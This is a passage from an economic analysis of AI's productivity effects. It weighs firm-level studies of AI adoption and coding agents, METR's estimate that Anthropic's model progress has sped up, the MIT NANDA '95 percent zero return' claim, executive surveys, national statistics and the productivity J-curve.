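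That objection does not apply to a September 2026 study from Denmark's central bank. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used an official survey that asks companies directly whether they use AI. They compared employment at each company that first used AI in 2023 with its earlier path. By late 2025, employment had fallen 11 percent further behind that path at adopters than at non-adopters. The entire gap came from companies with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. In the jobs most exposed to AI, employment was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other jobs. Wages did not respond. The slowdown was especially clear among younger and more educated workers, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

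These results weaken Humlum and Vestergaard's reply, although the two studies measure different things. The central bank's economists followed companies for almost a year longer, covered AI in general rather than chatbots alone, and looked at early adopters. Small companies that adopt new technology early may also have been growing unusually fast, in which case their growth might have slowed anyway. The effect was too small to show up in total Danish employment, and Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, suggested that the workers these companies did not hire had found jobs elsewhere. Slower hiring would mean higher productivity only if the companies' output held up better than their staffing.

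## Company records, executive surveys and national statistics

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of output because their project management programs log every code change and every finished feature. Chen and Stratton obtained such logs from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The logs cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

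The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use difference-in-differences to compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. They argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots took, and that these delays had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. That is plausible, though a firm in a hurry to release software might also speed up legal approval.

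After firms adopted coding agents, programmers added 30 percent more lines of code, saved 20 percent more changes and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggest code, had smaller effects of 12, 9 and 5 percent on the same measures, and only the 9 percent increase in saved changes was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the tasks and larger projects that teams marked as resolved. A task is resolved once its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after adoption, but the increases were not statistically significant. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. To check whether teams were completing fewer but bigger tasks, the researchers also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that tasks had grown.

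Much of the extra code apparently got stuck in review. With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

The 12 percent limit happens to match the break-even point of Zitron's hypothetical company, whose AI bill was nearly 12 percent of its payroll. At that price, even the largest gain compatible with the data would barely cover the cost. But a firm that pays $20 a month for AI tools for an engineer earning $125,000 needs a gain of only 0.2 percent. The study's figures are also averages across whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools and may have cost nothing in AI fees. The study therefore suggests that very large returns are unlikely, but it doesn't show that firms lost money.

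The firms did not make large savings on staff either. Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment after firms adopted agents. Their estimate for engineers alone was much less precise and was consistent with a fall of up to 13.8 percent.

### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving any trace.

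The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. For someone who adopted all three, output at each stage compares with its earlier level as follows:

| Stage | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

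Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more human attention. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong a constraint this is:

Y = (½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

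Here Y is finished output, C is code, H is human effort, and all three start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the code while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26 percent.

The study's headline figures can overstate the growth in total output, because they average each developer's percentage change regardless of how much that person produced before. If one developer goes from 1 to 3 commits a week and another from 20 to 30, the average increase is 125 percent, but their total output rises by only 57 percent. Agents used alongside the developer raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter. A company that employs full-time programmers should probably expect an increase closer to 62 percent.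 This may be one reason Chen and Stratton found much smaller effects.

More new apps appeared on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of them. The researchers cannot tell whether the additional apps are not very good or people have not found them yet. They also could not observe software that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies, which matters a good deal for the bubble argument because those companies pay for many of the coding tools.

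The effects were still growing when the data ended. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the increase in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in late 2025. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer and Musolff expect AI to relieve the later bottlenecks too as it improves.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) provides a more recent example from Microsoft. After the company introduced Claude Code and a similar agent from GitHub in early 2026, engineers who adopted them merged roughly 24 percent more pull requests, and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. Merged pull requests have at least passed review, but the study does not show whether the software is better or whether the extra output is worth the agents' cost.

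### Faster progress at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined internal data at the AI developer Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The estimate rests on an index that combines scores from many AI benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models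 were. Overall, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check this estimate. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

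METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become faster has every reason to buy more of it. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. To double the pace of progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply the researchers' effective labour by about 3.5. If research compute also doubled, doubling effective labour would be enough. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent when such growth in compute is included.

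Even if METR's central estimate is right, it is hard to compare with the studies of ordinary software companies. A benchmark score doesn't measure output per hour, and the estimate does not subtract what Anthropic spends on running its own AI. Anthropic's staff also use internal models that customers can't yet buy. The result does weaken the sceptics' case in one respect, because it suggests that the tools investors will depend on are improving faster than those in most of the published studies. The value to customers depends on whether better scores on well-defined tasks carry over to messier work, which METR regards as uncertain.

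### The claim that 95 percent of companies got nothing

Zitron cites the claim in MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that 95 percent of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI. This claim is more widely quoted than any of these records.

The other 5 percent of organisations put a custom or vendor-sold AI tool for a specific task into production. According to the report, 60 percent of organisations had evaluated such tools and 20 percent had run a pilot. The 95 percent therefore includes organisations that never tried one. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to production (5 / 20), so these figures imply a 75 percent failure rate for pilots. Confusingly, MIT NANDA also describes the 5 percent as a share of pilots.

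The headline figure excludes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. About 83 percent of chatbot pilots led to implementation, and employees at more than 90 percent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work. MIT NANDA says these tools mainly make individuals more productive without affecting their employers' profits. AI companies still earn revenue from employees' $20 subscriptions.

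"Zero return" is also a strong term for what the researchers measured. They counted a tool as successful only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so modest savings and large but unnoticed ones would not count. A procurement executive at a pharmaceutical company, discussing a tool that helps a team work faster, asked the researchers, "how do I quantify that impact?" The researchers acknowledge that their figures come from interviews, not company accounts, and that organisations may have defined success differently.

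Accounts of the sample differ. Fortune (2025) reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, whereas Virtualization Review (2025) reported 52 interviews and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. Both mention about 300 publicly announced AI projects. The report refers to 52 organisations, which fits the second account. If the 5 percent came from those 52, it would be two or three organisations.

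The research took place between January and June 2025, but large companies typically needed nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so some of the supposed failures may have been unfinished projects. MIT NANDA also has a stake in its conclusions, because it blames tools that cannot remember or learn, recommends agents that can, and develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report is reasonable evidence that many custom AI projects were stalling in early 2025, but it contains very little about how much money companies made or lost.

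### What executives report

A much larger survey reached a similar but less dramatic conclusion. For *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from February 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. Rogelberg's headline about thousands of CEOs was based on this survey.

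The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. They see sales and staffing figures that programmers don't, but they can't tell from those figures what part AI played. An executive who reports "no effect" may have looked for one and found nothing, or may have had no way of looking. METR's trial showed that people can badly misjudge AI's effect even on their own work.

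The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That would be a substantial gain for a national economy, but much smaller than the speedups in most experiments.

An American survey of executives at nearly 750 companies produced more favourable answers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that the executives reported gains in labour productivity on average, with large differences between sectors. A minority of firms with large gains could produce that average even if most firms saw no effect. In a May 2026 version, they described adoption as widespread but shallow and mostly limited to subscriptions. They also found a "productivity paradox", which they attribute to a delay before the gains show up in revenue.

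In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 37 percent of respondents reported at least some effect of AI on earnings, according to ITPro. That is hard to reconcile with zero return at 95 percent of organisations, but the share had not risen since the previous year.

### Small gains in national statistics

Sceptics who doubt company surveys can turn to national statistics, which depend less on opinions of AI. They can also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

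The calculation multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on them. Acemoglu assumed that AI could do or assist with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and that companies would find this profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the saving in labour costs Acemoglu used 27 percent, the average of the 40 percent in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14 percent in the early version of the customer-support study. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on each task is about 14.4 percent:

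0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

The forecast accepts the encouraging experimental results but is still small because it assumes that AI will affect so few tasks. It depends heavily on the assumption that companies will find AI profitable for 23 percent of exposed tasks, a figure from research on computer vision, which is a different technology from chatbots and coding agents. If companies found AI profitable for all the exposed tasks, the same formula would give 2.9 percent.

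In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Alexander Bick and colleagues working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used workers' reports to estimate that generative AI was saving 1.6 percent of all working hours in the United States, including the hours of people who did not use it. They calculated that this could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared. That is about twice Acemoglu's figure for a whole decade, although the two measure productivity differently. The estimate also relies on self-reports and assumes that people used the time they saved productively.

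Official figures are consistent with an effect of that size. American labour productivity grew by 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, a cumulative difference of nearly 2 percentage points. But productivity had fallen during 2022, so some of the extra growth may have been a rebound, and national figures cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes after the pandemic.

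More than a year later, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman still called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. These effects come from spending on AI and rising share prices, and would occur for a while even if the finished data centres turned out to be useless.

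### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox. Slok's remark that AI is everywhere except in the macroeconomic data echoes Solow's. American productivity growth picked up strongly from the mid-1990s, and many economists give computers much of the credit, but by then companies had been buying them for decades.

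One explanation for such delays is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed in a 2021 paper of that name. Suppose a company with 100 employees moves five of them from serving customers to reorganising its work around AI, and its sales fall by 5 percent. Its total hours have not changed, so its measured productivity also falls by 5 percent. The new way of working may be valuable, but statisticians do not count it as output. If it later increases sales, measured productivity rises, and a graph of the dip and recovery looks like a letter J.

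McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence that this happens with AI. They used census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profitability at first, with gains coming later. Older businesses suffered the largest losses. But these systems worked inside factories and often came with new robots, so a company that gives its office staff a chatbot may not have a similar experience.

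At first, a productivity gain that will arrive late looks much like one that will never amount to much. If AI added 0.07 percentage points to productivity growth every year, roughly Acemoglu's forecast, productivity would be 0.2 percent higher after three years and 0.7 percent higher after ten. If it added the same amount for three years and then a full point a year, productivity would still be 0.2 percent higher after three years, but about 7 percent higher after ten. Early national statistics would not show which of these was happening, and even the 0.2 percent would be hard to detect because ordinary growth varies by much more than that. With a true J-curve, the early figures could even be weaker in the case with the larger eventual gain.

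Companies' current behaviour offers a better clue. The J-curve depends on companies investing in changes to how they work, but Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm had mostly bought subscriptions and was adding little capital. That counts against the idea that most firms are already in the dip. However, retraining staff or giving them new AI-related tasks, as some Danish workplaces did, might not be counted as capital.
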